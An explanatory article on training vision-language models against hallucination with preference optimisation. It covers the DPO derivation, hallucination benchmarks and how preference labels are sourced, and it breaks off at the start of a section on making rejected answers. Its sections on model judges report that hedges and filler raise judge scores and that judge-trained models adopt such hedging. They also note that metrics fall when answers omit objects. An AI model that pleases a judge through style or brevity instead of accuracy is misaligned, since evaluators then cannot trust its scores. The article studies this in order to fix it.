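# Preference optimisation against hallucination in vision-language models: building image-grounded preference pairs from instruction data

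## Visual hallucination, instruction data and preference training

A vision-language model joins a language model to an image encoder so that it can answer in text about a picture. These models often describe things that are not there, such as a car on an empty road. Researchers call a statement grounded if the image supports it and a hallucination if it does not. Preference optimisation is one remedy. It trains the model on preference pairs, each with a chosen answer that fits the picture and a rejected one that does not, and shifts probability from the rejected answer to the chosen one. People can produce the pairs by comparing answers, but much of the material can also come from instruction data, the sets of images, questions and reference answers that developers already use to teach a model to follow requests.

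### How the models are built

The plainest design to follow is LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, put together from three parts. The image encoder, a pretrained network named CLIP, turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors. A connector, in the first LLaVA a single matrix, converts each of those vectors into one of the same length as the vectors that stand for words inside the language model. The language model, Vicuna, takes in the converted picture and the question as one sequence and produces the answer a token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole answer $y$, given image $v$ and question $q$, is a product over its tokens:

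$$p(y \mid v, q) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid v, q, y_{<i})$$

Each factor depends on both the image and the words already written, $y_{<i}$. Those earlier words can lead to hallucination by making the next word probable regardless of what the image shows.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first trained only the connector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained the connector and the language model together on instruction data. The image encoder stayed frozen throughout, so neither stage can recover details that it discards.

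Most of the experiments on preference training use the successor, LLaVA-1.5, usually the 7-billion-parameter version. Its training used 558,000 image-text pairs in the first stage and 665,000 instruction items in the second. The model is small and dates from 2023, but *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) was still comparing preference-trained versions of it in November 2026. Results on it may not carry over to larger and newer models.

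### What an instruction dataset contains

LLaVA's second stage used LLaVA-Instruct-150K, which holds 158,000 items: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 questions that call for reasoning. The images come from COCO, a large photo collection in which people have labelled objects of 80 kinds and written several captions for each image. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write the questions and answers. The GPT-4 they used accepted only text, so they gave it the captions and a list of bounding boxes, each an object name with four coordinates.

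One LLaVA example is a photograph of an underground car park. GPT-4 was given five captions about people loading luggage into a black vehicle, plus bounding boxes for objects such as a person, a backpack and a suitcase. It wrote a question about the type of vehicle with its answer, a paragraph placing three people around the car, and a question about the difficulty these people face (too many bags). In training, the photograph replaces the captions and boxes, so LLaVA learns to produce, from an image, answers that GPT-4 wrote without seeing it.

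A reference answer is therefore weaker evidence about the picture than it looks. *To See is to Believe* (2023), which presents a rival dataset written by a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, points out that data written from text alone can omit crucial details or introduce inaccuracies. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) found that some of LLaVA's items did not match their images and that an automatic filter could not easily remove them.

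Sun and colleagues also pointed out that whoever writes the reference answer doesn't know how much the model in training can make out in the image, and that a model trained to reproduce details it cannot make out learns to guess. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, ran something close to a test of this. They took a model that they had already trained against hallucination and fine-tuned it on 1,200 long image descriptions by GPT-4V, a stronger model. It then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects per answer, and the share of answers with an object hallucination, by human count, rose from 21.9% to 45.2%. GPT-4V's own rate on the same questions was 22.6%, so copying its mistakes can hardly be the whole explanation. Both weaknesses carry over to preference training whenever a researcher uses reference answers as the chosen answers in the preference pairs.

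### The two causes usually named

The standard account of what causes hallucination predates these vision-language models. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) studied older captioning systems and attributed hallucination mainly to misclassifying what is in the image and relying too heavily on which words go together. To distinguish the two causes, they trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone, then checked which would have made the same mistake. For example, one system captioned a plate of broccoli with a fork that was not there. The image-only model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the text-only model ranked "fork" first. Among the systems they tested, those that hallucinated more tended to make this kind of language-based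 error.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) divides the causes of hallucination in current designs in much the same way. The first cause is poor matching of image and text. Shown a farmland sign banning motor vehicles, LLaVA detected the sign but described it as a no-parking sign. The second is the language model's tendency to assume that things that usually occur together are both present. When asked whether there was a car on an empty road, LLaVA answered yes.

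*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) measured the tendency of models to name absent objects that often appear with those in the image. It examined the objects that four models wrongly reported in COCO images. Roughly half belonged to the ten most frequent of COCO's 80 object categories. In images with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the wrongly reported objects belonged to the ten categories that most often appear with dining tables.

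The source of the habit is less clear. Li and colleagues point to the instruction data, which mostly reuse COCO images and inherit their uneven mix of objects. Wu and colleagues point to the text on which the language model was originally trained. Roads and cars often appear together in both, so the frequency counts don't show which is the source. In support of their view, Li and colleagues compare LLaVA with InstructBLIP, whose instruction data came from many public datasets with short answers. Given the same request, InstructBLIP named a false object in only 3.4% of its captions, against 62.7% for LLaVA. But InstructBLIP's captions averaged 7.5 words and LLaVA's 90.7, so InstructBLIP had far fewer chances to make a mistake.

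### From preference pairs to a loss

Instruction training gives a model answers to imitate but no examples of answers to avoid, and cleaning the data does not add any. Sun and colleagues used a model trained to score answers to filter out 30%, 50% and 70% of LLaVA's data, then retrained on the remainder. Scores on their hallucination benchmark were largely unchanged. They attributed this to the lack of negative feedback but acknowledged that the filter may have been too weak.

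Preference training supplies the negative example. The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a separate reward model to people's comparisons and then trains the main model to earn high reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which optimises the same objective without the separate reward model.

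Let $x$ stand for the image and the question together, $y$ for an answer, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward, a number that is higher for better answers. The starting point is the objective of the older procedure:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\,[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the base model (the model before preference training). The KL term measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises that difference. Without the penalty, training could push the model towards strange answers for which the reward estimate is unreliable.

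This problem has an exact solution. The best model takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each one by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it in practice. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round, to give the reward in terms of the model:

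$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last ingredient is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical account of comparisons. It puts the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two rewards enters. Both answers belong to the same image and question, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. What remains is computable, and making the observed preferences as probable as possible gives the DPO loss for one pair:

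$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

*MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used $\beta = 0.1$ for vision-language models. At the start of training, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2$, about 0.693. If training then raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 4, the chosen answer becomes about seven times as probable and the rejected one about a fifty-fifth as probable. The log-ratios are now 2 and −4, so the scaled margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-4)) = 0.6$ and the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(0.6)$, about 0.437.

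Training slows on pairs that the model already orders correctly. Rafailov and colleagues showed that each pair's gradient is weighted by $\sigma$ of the negative margin. With the same figures, this weight is 0.5 at the start and about 0.35 once the margin reaches 0.6. It is above 0.5 for a pair that the model still orders incorrectly. When they removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, it can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less probable.

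### Counting false objects

Most claims in this field rest on a handful of measures, and the commonest is CHAIR, from the 2018 study by Rohrbach and colleagues. The scorer goes through a caption, maps the nouns to COCO's 80 kinds of object with a list of synonyms ("player" counts as a person), and checks each against the image's labels and its human captions. Two rates come out:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{false object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}} \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a false object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

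Lower is better for both. Many authors also report coverage, the share of the objects in the image that the caption mentions. On CHAIR, this is usually called recall. For example, *FADE* (2026) reports a CHAIRi of 14.8%, a CHAIRs of 49.8% and a recall of 80.6% for LLaVA-1.5, with captions of about 100 words.

To see why coverage matters, suppose a photograph contains only a dog, a couch, a book and a cup, and the caption mentions the dog, the couch, the book and a hallucinated remote control.

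| Objects in the caption | CHAIRi | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| dog, couch, book, remote | 1 of 4 = 25% | 3 of 4 = 75% |
| dog, couch, book | 0 of 3 = 0% | 3 of 4 = 75% |
| dog, couch | 0 of 2 = 0% | 2 of 4 = 50% |

Deleting the hallucinated remote improves the description, but also deleting the book, which is in the image, gives the same hallucination rate and tells the reader less. Neither CHAIRi nor CHAIRs can distinguish the two edits. Lee notes that a model can lower the rate by mentioning fewer objects, without getting any better at recognising what is in the image.

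Repetition also changes CHAIRi, because the metric counts every mention. Lee found that 57% to 65% of mentions in captions from LLaVA-1.5 and its preference-trained versions repeat an object the caption has already named. If the first caption in the table mentioned the dog three more times, its CHAIRi would drop from 25% to 14%, even though it would still mention the remote.

The wording of the prompt also has a large effect. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a short caption", they got a CHAIRi of 10.5%. When they asked for "a brief description", they got 18.8%, and the captions grew from 64 words to 91. Such differences in wording are one reason scores for the same model vary from paper to paper.

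### The other benchmarks

Object HalBench applies the CHAIR idea to 300 COCO images, using eight differently worded requests for a detailed description. In Yu and colleagues' version, ChatGPT picks out the objects in each answer, because they found this more accurate than matching against a word list. They report a response-level and a mention-level rate, which later authors often label CHAIRs and CHAIRi, so those names can refer to either the original CHAIR test or Object HalBench. The response-level rate is calculated only over answers that mention at least one COCO object. Neither rate measures how many of the objects in an image the answer mentions.

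*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses 1,004 images, taken largely from test sets and copyright-free collections so that models would not have trained on them. Annotators listed the visible objects in each image, including background ones such as a carpet or the floor, and absent objects that a model would be likely to imagine. The model is asked to describe the image, and its answers receive four scores: CHAIR (the share of mentioned objects that are false), Cover (the share of visible objects that are mentioned), Hal (the share of answers with any false object) and Cog (the share of mentioned objects that are on the list of likely imaginings). In the original tests, Qwen-VL, a weaker model than GPT-4V, did better on Hal (23.6% against 30.7%) but covered fewer of the objects (49.4% against 67.1%).

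AMBER computes a score for each answer and then averages the scores, whereas CHAIR and Object HalBench pool the object mentions from all answers first, as *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) explains. If one answer has two mentions, one of them false, and another has eight, all true, pooling gives 1 in 10, or 10%, while averaging 50% and 0% gives 25%. A "CHAIR" figure from AMBER is therefore not comparable to one from COCO.

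AMBER has a second part with yes-or-no questions about whether an object exists, its state, number or action, and whether two objects touch. Some authors report only this part, which has no coverage score.

MMHal-Bench goes beyond lists of objects. Sun and colleagues wrote 96 questions on which an early LLaVA model hallucinated. The questions fall into eight types, including counting, comparison, spatial relations and questions about something that is not in the picture. GPT-4 serves as the model judge (a language or vision-language model that scores or ranks answers). It rates each answer from 0 to 6, where 3 or more means no hallucination and more informative answers get higher marks. Papers report the average rating and the share of answers with a hallucination.

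Researchers disagree about how far to trust that judge, which receives no image, only the names of some objects and a human-written answer. Sun and colleagues found that it agreed with people in 94% of cases when deciding whether answers from two models contained a hallucination. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) reports that human checkers disagreed with about 20% of the scores they reviewed, with errors in both directions. Yu and colleagues thought the judge too unreliable at detecting hallucinations and had people detect them instead. The two percentages come from different samples, so they do not flatly contradict each other. Small differences on this benchmark still deserve little weight, because with 96 questions, a hallucination rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points even if every verdict is right. Sun and colleagues also warn that short or evasive answers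 can score well.

POPE, from Li and colleagues, asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", so it requires neither long answers nor a judge. Half the questions are about objects that are present and half about objects that are not. The absent objects are chosen in three ways: at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, and from the objects that most often accompany those in the picture. The last set, called adversarial, directly tests the habit of reporting a car because the image shows a road. The COCO version has 500 images and 9,000 questions.

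POPE measures accuracy, precision, recall and F1 (a combined score for precision and recall). Recall here is the share of present objects to which the model answers yes, not the share it mentions in a description. A model that answers yes to everything has perfect recall, 50% accuracy and an F1 of 67%, and several models in the original tests came close to this behaviour. A good POPE score also does not guarantee good descriptions. Sun and colleagues found that yes-or-no results were sometimes inconsistent with a model's detailed image descriptions.

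## Deciding what makes one answer better: human preference or support in the image

Ranking one answer above another in a preference pair requires a labeller and a criterion. The labeller may be a person or a model. The criterion may be how much the labeller likes the answer overall or how well the image supports it. The usual vocabulary doesn't separate these two choices. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes preference tuning as "aligning deep generative models with human preferences", which identifies the labeller but doesn't specify the criterion.

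Suppose a photograph shows a woman slicing bread at a kitchen counter with a cup beside her, and the user asks what is happening. Answer A is "A woman is slicing bread at a kitchen counter. There is a cup next to her." Answer B is "A woman is preparing breakfast in a bright, cosy kitchen. She is slicing a fresh loaf, with a cup and a jar of honey within reach." There is no honey in the picture. A labeller, whether a person or a model, may well pick B as the better answer overall because it is livelier and tells the user more, but would have to pick A if the criterion were fewer false statements. If B becomes the chosen answer, DPO makes the whole answer more probable, including the honey.

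### People who label for accuracy

The crowdworkers who labelled the data for LLaVA-RLHF, an early vision-language model trained on human comparisons, judged answers first by their support in the image. Sun and colleagues paid about $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons between answers to questions from LLaVA's instruction data. They told the crowdworkers to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations and to consider helpfulness only to break a tie. In one worked example, an answer about a sleeping cat lost because it put the cat's paws under its chest when they were in front.

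Sun and colleagues used the older procedure, in which a separate reward model has to be trained to apply the criterion. They built the reward model from the same kind of vision-language model that they were trying to correct, and it sometimes failed to detect hallucinations. Their remedy, Factually Augmented RLHF, gives the reward model facts alongside the answer. For COCO images, these are the five human-written captions. Sun and colleagues also penalised long answers, which tended to contain more hallucinations.

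A comparison on the 7-billion-parameter model shows why the extra facts mattered. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 86.3 on LLaVA-Bench, a GPT-4-scored test of general answer quality, and 1.8 on MMHal-Bench. Plain reinforcement learning raised the first score to 93.4 but left the second at 1.8. With the added facts, the scores were 94.1 and 2.1. Sun and colleagues attribute the plain version's lack of improvement on MMHal-Bench to the model earning reward with longer answers. Although people had labelled for accuracy, the reward was closer to a measure of how much they liked an answer overall.

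Even on MMHal-Bench, where the score improved, hallucinations did not become less frequent. In the full results, the average rating rose from 1.76 to 2.05 for the smaller model and from 2.43 to 2.53 for the 13-billion-parameter one. The share of answers with a hallucination went from 67% to 68% for the smaller model and from 55% to 57% for the larger. With 96 questions, such small changes in the hallucination rate are noise, so the rate was essentially flat and the higher ratings must reflect more informative answers.

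RLHF-V kept the human labellers but changed their task. Yu and colleagues argue that ranking whole answers is often ambiguous, since each of two long answers may have its own merits and mistakes. They split the difference between a chosen and a rejected answer into three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

$Y_p$ is the behaviour people want, $Y_s$ is a superficial pattern that happens to accompany it, such as certain favourite words, and $Y_n$ is random variation in phrasing. A ranking mixes all three, so Yu and colleagues had annotators rewrite only the false segments of an answer. In the kitchen example, an annotator would delete only the honey from B. The corrected B becomes the chosen answer and the original B the rejected one. Because both are equally lively, liveliness can't be the reason one is preferred.

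The annotators corrected answers to 1,400 prompts from Muffin, a 13-billion-parameter model. The corrected answers averaged 64 words and had an average of 2.65 corrected segments. Objects accounted for 41% of the corrections, positions for 20%, numbers for 17% and attributes for 10%, so the data covered much more than the false objects that CHAIR counts.

Ordinary DPO gives every token the same weight. Yu and colleagues wanted the corrected words to count for more, so they scored each answer as

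$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right]$$

where $y_u$ are the unchanged tokens, $y_c$ the corrected ones, $\gamma = 5$, and $N = |y_u| + \gamma |y_c|$ stops longer answers from scoring higher. In an answer with 60 unchanged tokens and 5 corrected ones, the corrections carry 25/85 of the weight, or 29%, instead of 8%.

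On Object HalBench, the share of answers with a false object fell from 50.5% for Muffin to 12.2%. On a separate set of 146 answers, which people checked for every type of hallucination, the fall was smaller, from 74.7% to 55.5%. The corrections explain only part of that fall, because Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on VQAv2, a human-labelled question-answering dataset, which alone lowered the rate to 65.1%. Adding the corrections with ordinary DPO lowered it to 57.5%, and the extra weighting lowered it by another two points, or about three answers.

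### Do human-preference methods neglect the image?

Human preference labels can reduce hallucination, even though LLaVA-RLHF used them and its hallucination rate stayed flat. People supplied all the preference labels for RLHF-V, and hallucination fell sharply. Unlike LLaVA-RLHF's annotators, RLHF-V's could produce a label only by checking the answer against the image.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether models hallucinate objects that usually go with a scene. They took the ten most common objects in living rooms, kitchens, bathrooms and streets, and compared how often models hallucinated them overall and in the matching scene. The rate was higher in the matching scene by an average of 9.2 points for LLaVA-1.5, 5.0 for GPT-4V and only 1.7 for RLHF-V. But RLHF-V started from a much lower rate, so its proportional rise was about the same as LLaVA-1.5's, a little over 40%. The corrections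 made these hallucinations much rarer but did not clearly reduce the scene's proportional effect.

The case for corrections over rankings is less clear. Yu and colleagues needed only 200 of their own corrections to match the result of training on 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's human rankings. However, the rankings compared answers from Sun and colleagues' model, whereas the corrections started from Muffin's own answers, so both the type of feedback and the source of the answers changed. The advantage may partly come from training a model on its own mistakes. The same correction data lowered LLaVA's hallucination rate by only 5.9% in relative terms, which is consistent with this explanation.

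Later methods still judged answers by accuracy but no longer used human annotators. RLAIF-V groups answers by how many hallucinations a model detects in them, and other methods take labels from CLIP or CHAIR. But accurate labels don't guarantee that DPO will make the trained model use the image, because training can also reduce the loss by exploiting patterns in the text.

### A model that rates overall quality

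Human checking is slow, and in *Silkie*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2023) replaced it with ratings from GPT-4V. Their dataset, VLFeedback, takes about 80,000 instructions from nine existing instruction datasets, including 19,614 from LLaVA's. For each instruction, they drew four models from a pool of twelve and collected an answer from each. GPT-4V looked at the image and rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethics. In each pair, the answer with the higher average rating was the chosen one. *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version of the dataset with more than 82,000 instructions.

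Here both the labeller and the criterion differ from RLHF-V's. Because the criterion is an average of ratings, a high helpfulness rating can compensate for a false statement. Suppose GPT-4V rates answer A 2 for helpfulness, 5 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics, and rates answer B 5, 3 and 5. The averages are 4.00 and 4.33, so B becomes the chosen answer even though its faithfulness rating is lower.

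Li and colleagues found that the distribution of faithfulness ratings closely matched that of helpfulness ratings, and they think helpfulness probably influenced the faithfulness ratings. They also checked GPT-4V against three people on 100 comparisons and found 83.1% agreement. But they asked the people about overall quality, so the result supports using GPT-4V to judge which answer people prefer overall but doesn't test how well it detects hallucinations.

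Training Qwen-VL-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model, on these labels produced Silkie. The training raised the model's MMHal-Bench score from 2.89 to 3.02 and its score on MM-Vet, a broad test of abilities, from 45.7 to 49.9. Length alone doesn't explain the gain, because the MMHal-Bench score dropped to 2.59 when Li and colleagues always chose the longest answer instead. When they always chose GPT-4V's own answer, the score was 2.81.

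In the most useful comparison of the two criteria, Li and colleagues trained Qwen-VL-Chat on RLHF-V's 1,400 corrections and, separately, on pairs from 1,400 VLFeedback prompts. The corrections improved the MMHal-Bench score but lowered scores on MM-Vet and a test of reasoning. The VLFeedback pairs improved scores on MM-Vet and a test of perception but left MMHal-Bench roughly unchanged. At this scale, each dataset mostly improved what its labellers had been looking for. Li and colleagues attribute the lower scores after training on the corrections to the narrow scope of the human data, which is plausible, since the two sets also contain different questions.

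### Stylistic phrases raise a judge's score

A model judge can also respond to wording that has nothing to do with the picture. In November 2026, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues tested this in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* by applying fixed editing rules to LLaVA-1.5's answers to the 96 MMHal-Bench questions. Eight rules added hedges, such as changing "there is" to "there appears to be". A ninth put "Based on the visual information in the image" at the front, and a tenth added a sentence of filler at the end. None of the edits added or removed an object or attribute. An answer that a bench "is empty" became one that it "appears to be empty", with a closing remark about how clearly the image captures the moment.

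Three judges then scored both versions with the benchmark's usual instructions.

| Judge | Score, original | Score, edited | Flagged as hallucinated, original | Flagged, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 2.38 | 2.58 | 56.3% | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.19 | 2.35 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.13 | 2.29 | 63.5% | 60.4% |

The scores rose by 0.17 to 0.20 (Liang and colleagues calculate the differences before rounding), and all three rises are statistically significant. They are small for a scale from 0 to 6, but larger than Silkie's total gain on MMHal-Bench, which was 0.13 under a different judge. The fall in flagged answers is much weaker evidence, as it amounts to three answers for two of the judges and one for Claude Opus 5.

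The experiment applies all the edits together, so it cannot show which of them affected the scores: the hedges, the opening phrase or the filler. The judges may also have been partly following their instructions, because the MMHal-Bench prompt permits expressions of uncertainty and encourages detailed analysis. That would still be a problem for anyone using the scores to measure hallucination.

Liang and colleagues next looked for the same pattern in training data. They selected VLFeedback pairs whose two answers differed in length by no more than 15%, and counted hedges such as "likely" and "appears to be". The chosen answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. The proportion of answers with any hedge was only slightly higher, 60.6% against 55.5%, so most of the difference comes from the number of hedges in the answers that hedge. This correlation does not show that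 the judge favours hedging, because the answers come from twelve models. If the better models also hedge more, the chosen answers would contain more hedges even under a perfectly fair judge.

After DPO on judge-labelled pairs, LLaVA-1.5 produced 2.3 times as many hedges as before across AMBER, Object HalBench and MMHal-Bench. "Seems to be" and its variants became about four times as common. On MMHal-Bench, where many questions need only a short answer, the share of answers with a hedge rose from 11% to 55%. These are total counts, so any increase in answer length would contribute.

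Training on the judge's labels still reduced the share of Object HalBench answers with a false object from 52.7% to 43.7%. Hedging is unlikely to explain that fall, because the benchmark counts an object whether the answer asserts it or says that it "appears" to be there. The model seems to have become somewhat more accurate while also adopting some of the writing style the judge prefers.

### When hedging is honest

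Hedging is sometimes appropriate. Sun and colleagues told their crowdworkers that an honest assistant should express its uncertainty, and a model that cannot make out a distant object does better to write "possibly a boat" than "a boat". Hedging is useful if the hedged statements are wrong more often than the plain ones, because the reader then knows which to doubt. If a model attaches "appears" to every statement, even that an obviously empty bench is empty, the reader cannot use the word to tell which statements are less certain.

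The MMHal-Bench instructions don't make this distinction. One worked example uses a photograph of an airport with a sign welcoming visitors to Houston, Texas. The answer says that the specific location cannot be determined from the image, and the instructions classify this as free of hallucination. But the sign gives the location, so the cautious statement is wrong about the picture.

A hedged answer can also hide a mistake. In one example, an image showed a motorcycle with nobody riding it. When asked the rider's gender, LLaVA-RLHF replied that the image did not provide enough information and that the rider could be a man or a woman. This was better than the original LLaVA's claim that the rider was a woman, but it still failed to say that there was no rider.

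Liang and colleagues counted hedges without checking whether they fell on the doubtful statements. Their results show that judge-labelled training makes a model hedge more, but not how much of that hedging reflects real uncertainty. The jump in hedging on short questions suggests that a good part of it is habit, though a proper test would compare how often hedged and unhedged statements are false.

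### A label from features shared by image and text

Liang and colleagues' own remedy avoids asking a judge at all. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For an activation $h$ it computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h-b))), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b$$

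where TopK keeps only the strongest features and training makes the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ as close as possible to $h$. Many of the features correspond to something a person can name, such as zebras or double-decker buses.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder may use one feature for a picture of a zebra and another for the word "zebra". The new version, MA-SAE, divides its dictionary of features into three banks. Only image tokens can activate the first bank, only text tokens can activate the second, and both can activate the third. For the smaller LLaVA-1.5, the shared bank holds 8,192 of the 20,480 features. Liang and colleagues want the text bank to capture style, and some of its features respond to phrases such as "seems to".

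An extra loss gives the shared features the same meaning on both sides. For each image and its text, Liang and colleagues average every shared feature's activation over the image tokens and, separately, over the text tokens. $C_{ij}$ is the correlation, across many examples, between feature $i$ on the image side and feature $j$ on the text side. With $n$ shared features, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1-C_{ii})^2 + \frac{\lambda}{n(n-1)}\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i} C_{ij}^2$$

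The first term makes a feature active in the text when it is active in the image, and the second lightly discourages features from duplicating one another. The training data is LLaVA-Instruct-150K, so the method reuses ordinary instruction data.

The grounding score of an answer is then a simple fraction. If $S_T$ is the set of shared features that the answer activates and $S_V$ the set that the image activates,

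$$\mathrm{Ground} = \frac{|S_V \cap S_T|}{|S_T|}$$

Suppose the kitchen photograph activates 39 of the 40 shared features in answer A and 90 of the 100 in answer B. The features for honey are among those it does not activate. The scores are 0.975 and 0.90, so A becomes the chosen answer.

Liang and colleagues tested the score on more than 2,000 accurate captions by replacing one object in each with an object not in the image, without changing style or length. When the replacement was random, the accurate caption scored higher in 94% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 82% for a model judge. When the replacement was an object that often appears in such scenes, the figures were 88% to 91% for the score and 79% for the judge. Hedging was almost equally common in chosen and rejected answers, with a ratio of 1.02.

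They then ran DPO on three models with the same VLFeedback answers, changing only the labels. The judge's labels here are GPT-4V's original ratings.

| Model | Labels | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER Cover | Object HalBench, answers with a false object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none (base model) | 7.7% | 51.8% | 52.7% |
| | model judge | 5.8% | 54.3% | 43.7% |
| | MA-SAE | 4.3% | 48.0% | 18.7% |
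| LLaVA-1.5-13B | none (base model) | 6.6% | 51.8% | 50.7% |
| | model judge | 6.1% | 54.8% | 41.3% |
| | MA-SAE | 4.1% | 49.6% | 26.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | none (base model) | 7.5% | 71.2% | 27.0% |
| | model judge | 7.9% | 71.2% | 30.3% |
| | MA-SAE | 6.9% | 72.5% | 21.0% |

The difference on Object HalBench is large for both LLaVA models. On InternVL3, the newest of the three, the judge's labels slightly worsened the result, while the grounding labels still improved it.

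Both LLaVA models also mentioned fewer of the objects in the image, unsurprisingly, since the grounding score, like CHAIR, does not penalise omissions. The chosen answer was shorter in 76% of the smaller LLaVA's pairs. Liang and colleagues therefore compared the grounding-trained and judge-trained models on the 442 AMBER images where both had named exactly the same real objects. CHAIR was 3.8% for the grounding-trained model and 5.6% for the judge-trained one, so brevity doesn't explain the whole advantage.

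Candidate answers of similar length also help. When each model supplied its own candidates, the typical length gap within a pair fell from 52% to 14%. The grounding labels then gave slightly higher coverage than the judge's labels on all three models. For the smaller LLaVA, the Object HalBench rate was 23.0% with the grounding labels and 42.3% with the judge's. Without separate banks for image and text, the rate was again 42.3%, so the separation seems essential.

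The score depends on the model's own reading of the image. If the model mistakes a lamp for a jar of honey, the image tokens may activate the honey features too, and the false statement will look grounded. The method should therefore work better on hallucinations that come from language habits than on those that come from misrecognition. The score also does little to reward hedging, because "possibly a jar of honey" and "a jar of honey" activate much the same object features. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly evaluated hallucinated objects and tested no model above 13 billion parameters.

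### A checklist for each image

Another remedy keeps the model judge but gives it a specific list of things to check. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, April 2026) uses strong models to write a separate rubric for each image and instruction. Every item has a criterion, a reference drawn from the image and a weight from 1 to 3. Essential items cover what the user asked for, and additional ones cover supporting facts or intermediate steps. The team shows the rubric writers an instruction dataset's human answers when these are trustworthy, but withholds noisy reference answers so that their mistakes don't enter the rubric.

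The judge gives each item 0, 0.5 or 1, does this three times, and keeps the median. The answer's reward is the weighted sum:

$$r = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

A chosen answer must get full marks on the essential items, apart from at most one half mark. A rejected answer must fail an essential item outright or get half marks on at least two. The two answers' rewards must also differ by a set margin. A pleasant opening phrase doesn't raise the reward unless an item includes it as a criterion.

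False additions are harder to catch with a rubric. A rubric for the kitchen photograph might give 3 points for slicing bread, 1 for the kitchen and 1 for the cup. Answers A and B would both score 5, and the honey would not lower the score unless an item covered it. The grounding score has the opposite weakness, since it penalises the honey but not a missing cup.

Yu and colleagues found that rubrics raised the average accuracy of an open judge, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, from 71.7% to 74.8% across five sets of preference comparisons, about level with GPT-5.4. However, the rubric made the judge slightly less accurate on one set. Asking the judge to reason step by step without a rubric lowered its average accuracy to 69.2%.

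They also trained the same model on pairs of its own answers. Labels based only on the final outcome reduced its average score on three tests from 81.1 to 75.8, whereas rubric labels raised it to 82.7. The tests cover diagrams, charts and multi-step reasoning, which suit a checklist of required facts. The tests don't measure how often the model adds false objects to a free-form description.

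## Making rejected answers by adding errors to reference answers

RLHF-V's annotators took flawed answers and removed the false parts. Adding false parts to answers presumed correct gives much the same kind of preference pair without annotators, and instruction datasets already supply such answers. The simplest procedure keeps the reference answer as the chosen one and has a language model write a false version of it as the rejected one.

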